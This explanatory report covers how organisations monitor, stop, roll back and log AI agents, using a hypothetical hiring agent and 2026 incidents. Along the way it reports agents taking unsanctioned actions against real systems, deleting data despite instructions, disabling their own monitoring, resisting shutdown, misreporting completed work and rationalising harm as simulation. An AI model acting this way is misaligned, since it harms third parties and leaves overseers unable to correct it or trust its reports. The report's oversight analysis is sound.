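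AI monitors are meant to make a better choice by examining the content of a run. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against cyber misuse to continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and to give the monitor a description of what the exercise permits (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If a run goes outside those limits, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. For its own tests, Anthropic built a monitor that also blocks the action before it takes effect.

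The description of what an agent is permitted to do matters as much in an office. A monitor with only the recruiter's request would not flag anything her agent did. If the firm also gave the monitor the current job requirements, it could raise an alert as soon as the agent scored a candidate against a different list.

#### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful runs are rare. Suppose a firm's agents complete 100,000 runs a month and ten of them contain a seriously harmful act. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

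| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 98,990 | 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Only nine of 1,009 alerts are real, or fewer than one in 100. If each alert takes five minutes to review, they take up about 84 hours a month, half of a full-time job. In general, if p is the share of runs that are harmful, d the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless runs that it flags, then

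share of alerts that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Catching every harmful run would barely help, because it would add one real alert to a thousand false ones. Cutting false alarms to one harmless run in 1,000 would help much more, since about one alert in 12 would then be real. But a monitor that raises fewer alerts will usually miss more harmful runs.

A firm can also have a second monitor review what the first one flags. If both have the same error rates and their errors are unrelated, people would receive about 18 alerts a month, eight of them real. Assuming unrelated errors is optimistic when both monitors are similar models examining the same text. Anthropic used two stages when it searched 481 million past transcripts for unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude's review of those found no serious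 incident beyond the four Anthropic already knew about.

Someone who has dismissed many false alarms is poorly prepared for a real one. Anthropic reports a related problem in training, where its automated monitors flagged flawed environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises). In some cases, human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer. The reviewers faced the same choice as someone watching a live agent: to trust a warning or explain it away. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing such warnings.

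Monitors have also missed serious behaviour, including one of the four incidents. Anthropic found that a new monitor based on models' reasoning would not have caught it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents have also interfered with monitoring. A firm should therefore run its monitor where the agent has no permission to change it, and shouldn't treat a lack of alerts as proof that a run went well.

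### What the model's written reasoning can and can't reveal

An agent's written reasoning can reveal a mistake before the agent acts on it. If the recruiter's agent wrongly writes "The role requires five years' experience" before it scores the first applicant, a colleague who reads that line can correct it at once. If she saw only the scores, she would have to compare dozens of applicants to find the pattern.

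But models don't always put into words everything that affects their choices, so Anthropic calls reading the text "a useful but imperfect tool". It learned this partly from its own mistake. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during security tests. It said the models appeared to have believed that those systems were part of a simulation, as they had repeatedly written. In September, Anthropic withdrew its account of what the models believed and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what they had written.

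Anthropic had changed its mind after a series of experiments. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, from points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. If the model had acted because it believed it was in a simulation, stronger signs that its surroundings were real should have changed its behaviour. These signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

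UK government researchers found much the same in their own replications. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating the people affected as simulated. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies, and suggest that such reasoning could make monitoring harder.

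An agent writing that it is about to do something harmful is therefore a very good reason to look closer, but its writing that everything is fine is a poor reason to stop looking. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise recommend that people who test models take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. For an office agent, this means a monitor should compare the explanation with the actions, and at least one monitor should judge the actions without seeing the explanation.

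Training could make written reasoning even less useful. If developers reward a model for how its reasoning looks, it may learn to produce acceptable text without changing what it does. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear evidence that this made the models harder to monitor, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough grading of this kind would make the reasoning less informative. Anthropic found similar accidents in a fraction of its own training runs and has added technical safeguards against them. Both companies try to avoid grading reasoning, but customers can't check whether they succeed.

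### How the AI Security Institute detected an incident

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to detect unwanted behaviour by agents in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In ten of those runs, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

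For these tests, AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to measure the most that the models could do. The public couldn't buy the models in that configuration. The incident is therefore little evidence of how often ordinary agents behave this way, but it shows how long people can take to notice.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. It then spent several days going through all 122 runs to find out what else had happened.

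AISI took up to three days to learn of the behaviour, though it then responded quickly. The alert came from general network security monitoring rather than from monitoring designed for the test. AISI acknowledges that purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It had also judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models advanced.

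In the most serious case, the agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project, and a project maintainer outside AISI recognised the problem and rejected the change. The maintainer was better placed to stop the agent than somebody watching a screen, because they knew the project, gained nothing if the agent finished its task, and had to approve the change before it could go in. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm, but it warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

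False alarms would have been a much smaller problem here than in an ordinary office. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. With the error rates from the earlier example, roughly 96% of a monitor's alerts would have been real, compared with fewer than 1% in the office. A firm with little time to review alerts should therefore focus on runs where harm is most likely, such as those with broad access or an unusually difficult goal.

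AISI (2026) reports that it has since done extensive work on monitoring and on isolating its tests, and it no longer allows internet access by default. Anthropic required its outside testers to commit to the monitoring rules described above before letting them resume testing unreleased models.

### Getting an alert to someone in time

An hour from alert to containment was fast for AISI, but it could be too slow for the recruiter's applicants. Suppose the agent sends six rejections a minute, so all 390 take 65 minutes. A monitor detects the outdated requirement after the tenth email and messages a colleague, who looks at her phone 15 minutes later. If she then needs an hour to work out what the agent has been doing, it will have sent the last email about 12 minutes before she is ready to act.

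A more specific alert would shorten that hour. "Unusual activity in the hiring run" would send her to the logs, but she could decide within five minutes if the alert showed that the agent is rejecting people for lacking five years' experience, a requirement from last year's advert that isn't in the current one. About 130 rejections would have gone out by then, and she could still prevent the other 260. Olsen and Goodrich anticipated this problem, noting that automatic alerts can slow people down if they don't understand why the system picked a particular robot.

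The alert also has to go to somebody who is on duty and has the authority to intervene. AISI had a security team that could end every run. The recruiter's firm has a colleague who might check her phone on a Saturday and might not have permission to intervene. An alert to the recruiter, who is asleep, would have no effect until she woke up.

It is safer for the monitor to pause the agent before alerting a person, because the agent then can't send emails while she decides, whether she takes five minutes or five hours. But a false alarm then holds up a harmless run, so the firm might have the monitor pause the agent only for actions that can't be undone and send a message about the rest.

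A monitor of this kind fits Article 14 of the AI Act better than an automated check that replaces a person. Article 14(4)(a) requires that overseers be able to monitor the system and detect anomalies, and an alert helps them do so. If the firm has nobody on call over the weekend, though, the monitor can only hold the rejections, and the recruiter's shortlist will be unfinished on Monday.

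## Stopping an agent and undoing what it did

Suppose the alert does reach a colleague on duty, and she decides to stop the hiring run. Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop that leaves them in a safe state. Blocking the model's next tool call is easy, but by Saturday the run may include programs, timers and queued letters that can continue without the model.

### What has to stop

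The agent may, for example, have written a small program that sends one rejection letter every ten seconds, started it with a single tool call, and moved on to the calendar. If the colleague's button only blocks new tool calls, pressing it stops the agent, but the program keeps sending letters.

A complete stop would go roughly in this order:

1. Block the next tool call, for the main agent before its sub-agents. Otherwise the main agent may start a new sub-agent to replace one that has disappeared.
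2. Hold outgoing messages at the mail server. This comes early because nobody can take back a letter once it has left.
3. Stop the programs that the agents started. A program that sends letters can end at once, but one that is writing to the database should first finish or cancel its current change.
4. Remove scheduled jobs and triggers. If the agent starts whenever a new email arrives, the first reply from an annoyed applicant will set it off again.
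5. Withdraw the agent's credentials, including any keys it created during the run. Anything that the earlier steps missed will then fail when it next tries to log in.
6. Check the mail server, the database and the calendar to find out what actually happened.

The last step can't rely on the agent's own summary. *Agents of Chaos* documents several cases in which agents reported completing a task but the state of the system contradicted their reports.

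In an emergency, it makes sense to withdraw the credentials first, since this also cuts off programs that nobody knows about. But this can interrupt a change halfway. Some services also check a key only at login, so a session already open may continue until it expires.

### Why an abrupt halt can leave harm behind

Suppose the colleague stops everything after the agent has sent 195 of the 390 rejections and none of the invitations. Half of the unsuccessful applicants now have a rejection based on last year's advert, and the other half have heard nothing. The ten people on the shortlist don't know about their interviews, even if one of them has a slot at nine on Monday.

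The database may be wrong too. If the agent marked all 390 people as rejected before it began writing to them, half of them are listed as rejected but were never sent a letter. If it records each letter after sending it, it can be stopped after a letter has gone to someone but before recording it, and that person will get a second letter when someone resumes the run.

This run would be in a safe state once no more letters are going out, the database matches the mail server's list of sent letters, and a named person is dealing with the invitations and the mistaken rejections. The maker doesn't know that the firm is hiring, so it seems most workable for the firm to define the safe state for its task and for the maker to supply the controls to reach it.

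One such control is to have the agent work in small units, each of which it either completes or cancels. The overseer can then choose between stopping after the current unit and stopping immediately. Letting the agent finish its current letter results in at most one more rejection. If the agent were deleting files, the colleague would want it to stop immediately, even if that left a mess.

### When people could not stop an agent in time

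In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her email to OpenClaw, an autonomous agent running on her Mac mini. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. On her main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails without waiting for her.

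Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). The agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine, according to a screenshot described in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. These details come from Yue's own posts, in which she called it a "rookie mistake" to trust the agent with her real inbox after testing it on a small one.

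Yue's instruction to wait had failed, probably because the larger inbox forced the software to condense its record of the conversation. The location of the stop control also mattered. A message telling an agent to stop works only if the model acts on it, whereas ending the agent's programs doesn't depend on the model. Yue could end them only at the machine, and she was lucky to be close to it, but the recruiter's colleague might be an hour from the office.

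Sometimes an agent finishes a harmful action before anyone could read an alert and stop it. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, and the backups on the same storage volume. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* attributes the loss to a single command.

People may also have enough time to stop an agent but decide not to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's on-call staff investigated suspicious activity by agents in June 2026 and concluded that they didn't need to stop the evaluation. Weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since made pausing the default when staff are unsure. According to Fortune (2026), its monitoring tools should now raise an alert within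 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Which agents have a documented stop

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Another four run autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to get involved between sending a request and receiving the result.

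Some business platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If stopping the hiring run also stops the agents that pay invoices and answer customers, the colleague will want to be very sure before she presses the button, and more letters will go out while she checks.

The survey covers products as they stood at the end of 2025, and some have probably changed since. Staufer and colleagues read documentation and tried demos where they could, but didn't test how the agents behaved. A company may have a stop control that it never described in public. It seems more worrying that a documented button may halt the conversation on the screen but leave a background program running. The figure of 20 doesn't show how many of those products would complete the six steps above.

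Companies have begun to sell more precise controls. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but also reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

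Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, and OpenAI's agents disabled their own monitoring as recently as 2026, so a firm shouldn't assume that newer models will always stop when told to. The colleague should be able to withdraw the agent's keys through an account that the agent can't use or change.

### Restoring and compensating

Once the run has stopped, the firm can restore some things to how they were on Friday. For others, it can only reduce the harm by taking a new step, which engineers call a compensating action. The firm's options depend mostly on what it set up before the run.

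| Means of undoing | How it works | In the recruitment run | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | The system keeps earlier copies | The firm restores Friday's database | Letters that have left, and the loss of later changes by other people |
| Delayed deletion | Deleted data stays recoverable for a set time | The firm recovers applications that the agent deleted | Anything that nobody notices before the time runs out |
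| Held messages | The mail server keeps each message for a while before sending it | The colleague cancels the letters still waiting | Letters that have left |
| Staged changes | The agent works on a copy, and a person transfers the result | The firm discards the copy | Mistakes that the person transferred |
| Compensating action | A new action offsets the old one | The firm withdraws the rejections and reopens the applications | The applicant's distress, or a job she has accepted elsewhere |

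#### Restoring data

Restoring an old version removes good changes along with bad ones. Replit, a company whose agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests, has a rollback feature that discards everything after a chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits, according to its documentation as quoted by The Stack. If the recruiter's firm restores Friday evening's version of its database, it also loses the new phone number that a colleague entered on Saturday. The firm should copy the list of sent letters before it restores anything, because Friday's database will list all 390 people as still under consideration, and the firm won't be able to tell from it which 195 need an apology.

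The user also has to know that the agent's action can be undone. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze meant to prevent changes to live systems. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly said that a rollback wouldn't work. He recovered the data manually and later said he should have challenged the agent's answer.

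Replit's chief executive announced the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback systems, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation is probably the most valuable change, since evidently nothing in place during the freeze could stop a deletion.

#### Delaying deletion

PocketOS lost its data partly because the agent deleted it through the API, the interface through which programs send commands. Its hosting company, Railway, already kept volumes for 48 hours after a customer deleted them through the website's dashboard, but deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. The safeguard therefore covered people, who are slow and can see a warning, but not software, which can delete everything in one command. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost*, an employee explained the same difference between the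 dashboard and the API to another customer who had lost a volume that April.

At first PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup and rebuilt customer records from payment histories, calendars and email confirmations, according to Botcrawl. This kind of compensation is slow and incomplete. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports. PocketOS couldn't have counted on that, because Railway had initially indicated that it couldn't recover the database.

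Railway (2026) has since extended its 48-hour delay to cover deletions made through the API. This would help many users, but the delay is too short for a firm that leaves agents alone over a weekend. If the recruiter's agent deleted an application at six on Friday evening, the 48 hours would end at six on Sunday, before anybody came back to work.

#### Holding messages

A hold on outgoing mail gives the firm a similar grace period. If the agent sends r messages a minute, the firm stops it t minutes after the first mistake, and the mail server holds each message for h minutes, then the number of messages that escape is

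r × (t − h), or none if h is at least t.

A colleague with a clear alert could act almost 22 minutes after the first letter. At six rejections a minute, about 130 would go out before then. Holding each letter for ten minutes cuts that to about 70, and holding it for half an hour cuts it to none. This only works if stopping the agent also cancels the queue. Otherwise the held letters will still go out on schedule.

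#### Compensating for what cannot be restored

Speed still matters for letters that have already been sent, because an applicant may accept another job on Saturday afternoon. But if the firm immediately tells all 195 people that they are being considered again, many will receive a second rejection a week later. The firm could first find the applicants whom the agent rejected only for lacking five years' experience and write to them straight away. Someone should still review the rest, because no person took part in rejecting them either.

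Before an agent runs, a developer can pair each tool with an action that reverses it. For example, creating a calendar entry is paired with deleting it, and changing a status with restoring the old one. A rejection can't be unsent, so a mistaken one can only be followed by a letter of correction, which a person should write. To undo a run, the software can then work backwards through the agent's actions and stop for a person whenever it reaches one it can't reverse.

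### How many actions are irreversible

The best available figure for irreversible actions is still Anthropic's 0.8% of tool calls. An agent makes many calls, so the chance that a run includes at least one irreversible action can be much higher. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). But real actions aren't independent. Irreversible ones probably cluster in certain kinds of work, with many coding runs containing none while the recruiter's run contains 400.

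The estimate has other weaknesses. Anthropic sampled individual calls rather than runs, which gives extra weight to agents that make many small edits. Some of the actions may have been simulations that affected nobody. The figure also covers only one company's models and doesn't measure how much harm each action could do.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on the service that carries it out. Deleting a volume through Railway's API was permanent in April 2026, but in May the same command could be undone for two days afterward. Companies that run databases, mail servers and payment systems can therefore make agents safer without changing the agents.

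### What algorithmic trading does differently

Financial regulations have required kill switches for years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms whose software sends orders to markets by itself. Under Article 12, a firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, trading desk or client is responsible for each order. It needs this information to cancel only one algorithm's orders.

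ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that firms may use several switches and procedures, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them. ESMA also recommends gradual procedures where a sudden withdrawal could disturb the market. Article 14 of the regulation has its own version of a safe state: a firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. The firm must also plan how it will manage the remaining orders and positions, and test its arrangements every year.

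Several of the rules limit how much depends on a person being quick:

- After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.
- Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.
- Both the trader and an independent risk function must monitor trading, so the person who benefits from a trade isn't the only one watching.
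- Firms must regularly test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

At six rejections a minute, a five-second alert would arrive before the next letter. Under OpenAI's procedure for its own training runs and evaluations, up to an hour can pass between detection and a pause, enough for 360 letters. This comparison makes trading oversight look somewhat faster than it is, because the five seconds apply only to the alert, and the person who receives it only has to act as soon as possible. A trading alert can also rely on prices and order volumes, which software can measure easily, while no such number would reveal that a job advert is out of date.

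A kill function works in trading because orders have features that most of an agent's actions lack.

| | Algorithmic trading | A general-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where actions go | Trading venues to which the firm has connected | Any mailbox, website or database within the agent's reach |
| How to cancel them | The firm can withdraw any order that nobody has executed | Each service has its own undo, or none |
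| Whose actions they are | The firm can trace each order to an algorithm and a trader, desk or client | The agent often acts through its user's account |
| Who else can stop them | The trading venue | Usually nobody who knows about the run |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders, for instance when the member is technically unable to do so itself. Yue had no one to call who could have done the same for her inbox. Outsiders may not even recognise an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 products publish stable details that websites can use to verify them, and that six identify themselves to websites in much the same way as an ordinary Chrome browser.

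Even in trading, a kill function cancels only orders that are still waiting. If the algorithm has already bought shares by mistake, the firm has to sell them, possibly at a loss. The rules also depend on national supervisors to enforce them. When ESMA (2026) issued new guidance for these supervisors in February, it said that their practices had diverged on matters such as pre-trade controls, testing and outsourcing.

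The recruiter's firm can still give its agent's letters most of the features that make an order easy to cancel. It could send all the letters through one mail server, label each with the agent and the run that produced it, and hold them for half an hour before delivery. After 20 rejections, the server could refuse to send more until a named employee switches it back on. The firm could also call the colleague on a quiet Saturday and ask her to stop a test run.

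## Records, review and incident reports

Before the firm can write to the applicants it wrongly rejected, a reviewer has to find out who they are and where the five-year requirement came from. The reviewer needs a record of the first run because, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out, the same agent can take different steps each time it does the same task. A second run might open the current advert and show no error.

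### What a useful record contains

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats a run as a sequence of steps, each with a type of action, an input and an output. A reviewer needs the whole sequence, including the steps of any sub-agents, because steps that are each permitted can together break a rule. For example, an agent might read a colleague's sick note and then mention it to a candidate.

To work out who decided what, the reviewer also needs:

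- the user's instructions, word for word
- the versions of the model, the harness and the settings
- the agent's permissions and the name of whoever granted them
- each approval, with what the person saw at the time
- the decisions of any automated check
- the name of the overseer on duty

The harness should write this log, and the firm should store it where the agent can't change it. It has to be separate from the condensed record that the model works from during a long run, because that record leaves things out.

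Suppose the recruiter had approved a plan before going home. Part of the log might look like this:

| Time | Who or what acted | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Fri 17:48 | Recruiter | Asks for a shortlist from 400 applications, ten invitations and 390 rejections by Monday |
| Fri 17:48 | Harness | Starts agent version 4.2. Permissions: read mailbox and calendar, edit database, send email (granted by the IT manager in March). Overseer: none |
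| Fri 17:50 | Agent | Proposes a plan: "Find the advert, score the applications against it, pick ten, write to everybody" |
| Fri 17:51 | Recruiter | Approves the plan |
| Fri 17:52 | Agent | Searches the mailbox for the advert. Results: this year's version and last year's |
| Fri 17:53 | Agent | Opens last year's version |
| Fri 17:55 | Agent | Sends the criteria to four sub-agents, including "at least five years' experience" |
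| Fri 18:20 | Sub-agent 3 | Scores applicant 212 at 41 out of 100. Reason: "four years' experience" |
| Sat 09:14 | Automated check | Allows a rejection email to applicant 212, because the user asked for rejections |
| Sat 09:14 | Mail server | Sends the email |

The recruiter approved the plan two minutes before the agent opened the advert, so she can't have approved the five-year requirement. If the log had recorded only "plan approved", a reviewer might have concluded that she had. No person decided anything about applicant 212. The IT manager let the agent send email, and the automated check compared the email with the request but didn't assess the score.

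The search results matter too, because they show that the current advert was in the mailbox and the agent picked the wrong one, a fault for the maker to fix. If the search had returned only last year's advert, the firm would have to ask why nobody had given the agent the new one.

The log doesn't show why the agent chose the older advert. The agent's written reasoning might, but it is unreliable evidence. A better way to find out is to give the agent the same two search results many times, varying the dates or titles, and see which advert it opens. This only works if the maker still has that version of the model, which is one reason to record version numbers.

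Agents often act through their user's account. If the recruiter's agent did, the mail server would list her as the sender of all 400 emails, including those sent while she slept. If the agent had its own account, its actions would be easy to tell apart from hers.

### What the AI Act requires

Five provisions of the AI Act deal with records and incidents. All of them concern high-risk systems, so none will apply to the recruiter's agent before December 2027.

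| Provision | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Design the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Do the same with the logs under its own control |
| Article 72 | Provider | Plan and run a system for collecting and analysing data on how the product performs after sale |
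| Article 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened |

Article 12 is vague about what goes into a log. Logged events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include details such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. The maker of a hiring agent could therefore record every score and error message but leave out which advert the agent opened. The unfinished European standard on oversight also covers logging and may close this gap.

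The phrase "under its control" can also mean that the record is split between the maker and the firm. If the maker hosts the agent, the maker may hold the logs of tool calls while the firm holds only the mail server's list of sent messages. Neither could work out what happened over the weekend from its own records alone, so the firm should secure access to the maker's logs in its contract.

#### What counts as a serious incident

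Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights

The recruiter's case could well fall under the last of these, because rejecting 390 people over a weekend without human involvement probably breaches Article 22 of the GDPR, which protects a fundamental right to data protection.

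A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities.

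After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The maker of the recruiter's agent would have to preserve the faulty version while repairing the one its customers use.

### Full logs and data protection

A complete log of the hiring run would contain a second copy of 400 CVs. If the agent had opened a colleague's sick note while looking for the advert, the log would contain that too, and people who were never meant to see the note could read it. The log would also show when the recruiter worked and how long she spent on each approval, which an employer could use to rate her.

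The GDPR lets a firm use only the personal data it needs for a given purpose, and keep that data only as long as necessary. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act are subject to data protection law, so the six-month minimum doesn't override these limits. But the GDPR also gives the firm reasons to keep records. The firm has to be able to demonstrate that it complied, and an applicant can ask how the firm actually reached an automated decision. Without a log, the firm could describe only how the agent was supposed to work.

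The practical dispute is therefore mostly about what the log contains and who can read it. One solution is to log references instead of contents. The entry for applicant 212 would give a number, a score and a reason, and the CV would stay in the applicant database. For the advert, the log could store a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. The code changes if anyone edits the file, so a reviewer could confirm which version the agent read.

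However, a hash can't restore a lost document. If the firm deletes the old advert and the CVs after a few months, the log will show that the agent read something and scored someone at 41, but nobody will be able to check whether the score was fair. It makes sense to keep the documents behind consequential decisions for as long as people can challenge those decisions, and to delete the rest sooner. Access to the log should be limited to people who need it, such as someone investigating a complaint, which excludes the recruiter's manager.

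### Reviewing more runs than anyone can read

A firm that logs everything soon has more records than its staff can read. The developers who skimmed their agents' output had too much to read from a single run.

#### Random samples

The simplest method is to read a random selection. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains a certain fault. The chance that a sample of n runs includes no faulty run is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that number must be no higher than 0.05:

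0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

As a rule of thumb, the sample must be three divided by the fault rate, so the firm has to read about 3,000 runs. At five minutes a run, this would take one person about 250 hours, or more than six working weeks.

If reviewers read 3,000 runs and find no faults, they can be fairly confident only that the fault rate is below one in 1,000. A firm with 100,000 runs a month could still have close to 100 faulty ones. This assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half, they need to read almost 6,000 runs to be equally confident.

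The formula assumes that the firm has far more runs than it samples. If it has only 1,000 runs and one is faulty, it must read 950 of them for a 95% chance of finding that one. Small firms with rare faults can't save much work by sampling.

Sampling works much better within the recruiter's run, where 140 of the 390 rejected applicants lost their chance because of the old advert. A random sample of ten rejections would include at least one of them 99% of the time.

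#### Samples weighted by risk

Suppose a firm's agents complete 100,000 runs a month, and 2,000 of these involve decisions about people. Serious faults occur in 20 of those 2,000 and in 10 of the other 98,000. The firm has time to read 400 runs.

| How the firm picks 400 runs | Chance of including at least one serious fault |
|---|---|
| At random from all 100,000 | 11% |
| 300 from the 2,000 about people, 100 from the rest | 96% |

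The 100 runs from the larger group are unlikely to contain a serious fault, but reading them can show whether the firm has sorted its runs correctly. For example, an agent that was supposed to tidy a calendar may have written to customers. To estimate the total number of faults, the firm has to correct for the uneven sample, because each sampled run about people represents about seven runs, while each of the others represents 980.

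#### Automated search

Software can also search every run and flag those that look suspicious, so that people read only a small share of them. Such searches are most useful once somebody knows what to look for. After Monday's discovery, the firm could search its earlier hiring rounds for every run in which the agent opened an advert that wasn't the latest version, and might find that the agent rejected people for the same reason in the spring.

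### Anthropic's searches of its own test records

Anthropic searched its own records in the summer of 2026, and the results depended heavily on which records it searched. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs. The company began reviewing them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All three occurred in tests, not in customers' use of Claude.

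Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample would have needed about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. Until then, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews only on a sample of its test transcripts, after the fact, so it is not surprising that the incidents went unnoticed.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Members of the US Congress complained in a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that it had gone undetected for roughly three months and that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed anything.

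The search also left out a set of transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic found them in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. If Anthropic had kept its test records for only six months, the minimum that the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, the evidence would have been gone by then.

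This fourth incident prompted a two-stage search of roughly 481 million transcripts from Anthropic's internal security testing team, other evaluations, training environments, sub-agents and other sources. The first stage scanned for web addresses and similar signs of internet access, and flagged about 2% of the transcripts, or 9.2 million. One person spending five minutes on each would need more than 400 years of full-time work to read them, so Anthropic had Claude review them instead. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

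That is fairly reassuring, since the search could find the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. But four is a small sample, and Anthropic had designed the search with those incidents in mind. A scan for web addresses also wouldn't detect other kinds of harm, such as the recruiter's agent using the old advert, however often that happened.

Anthropic gave METR broad access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. Outside access matters because a company that searches its own records also chooses what to search for. In their letter, the members of Congress asked for METR's full findings.

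### How long the people affected waited

Two other cases from 2026 add a further delay, between the developer's discovery and the moment when the affected organisation hears of it.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one incident from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

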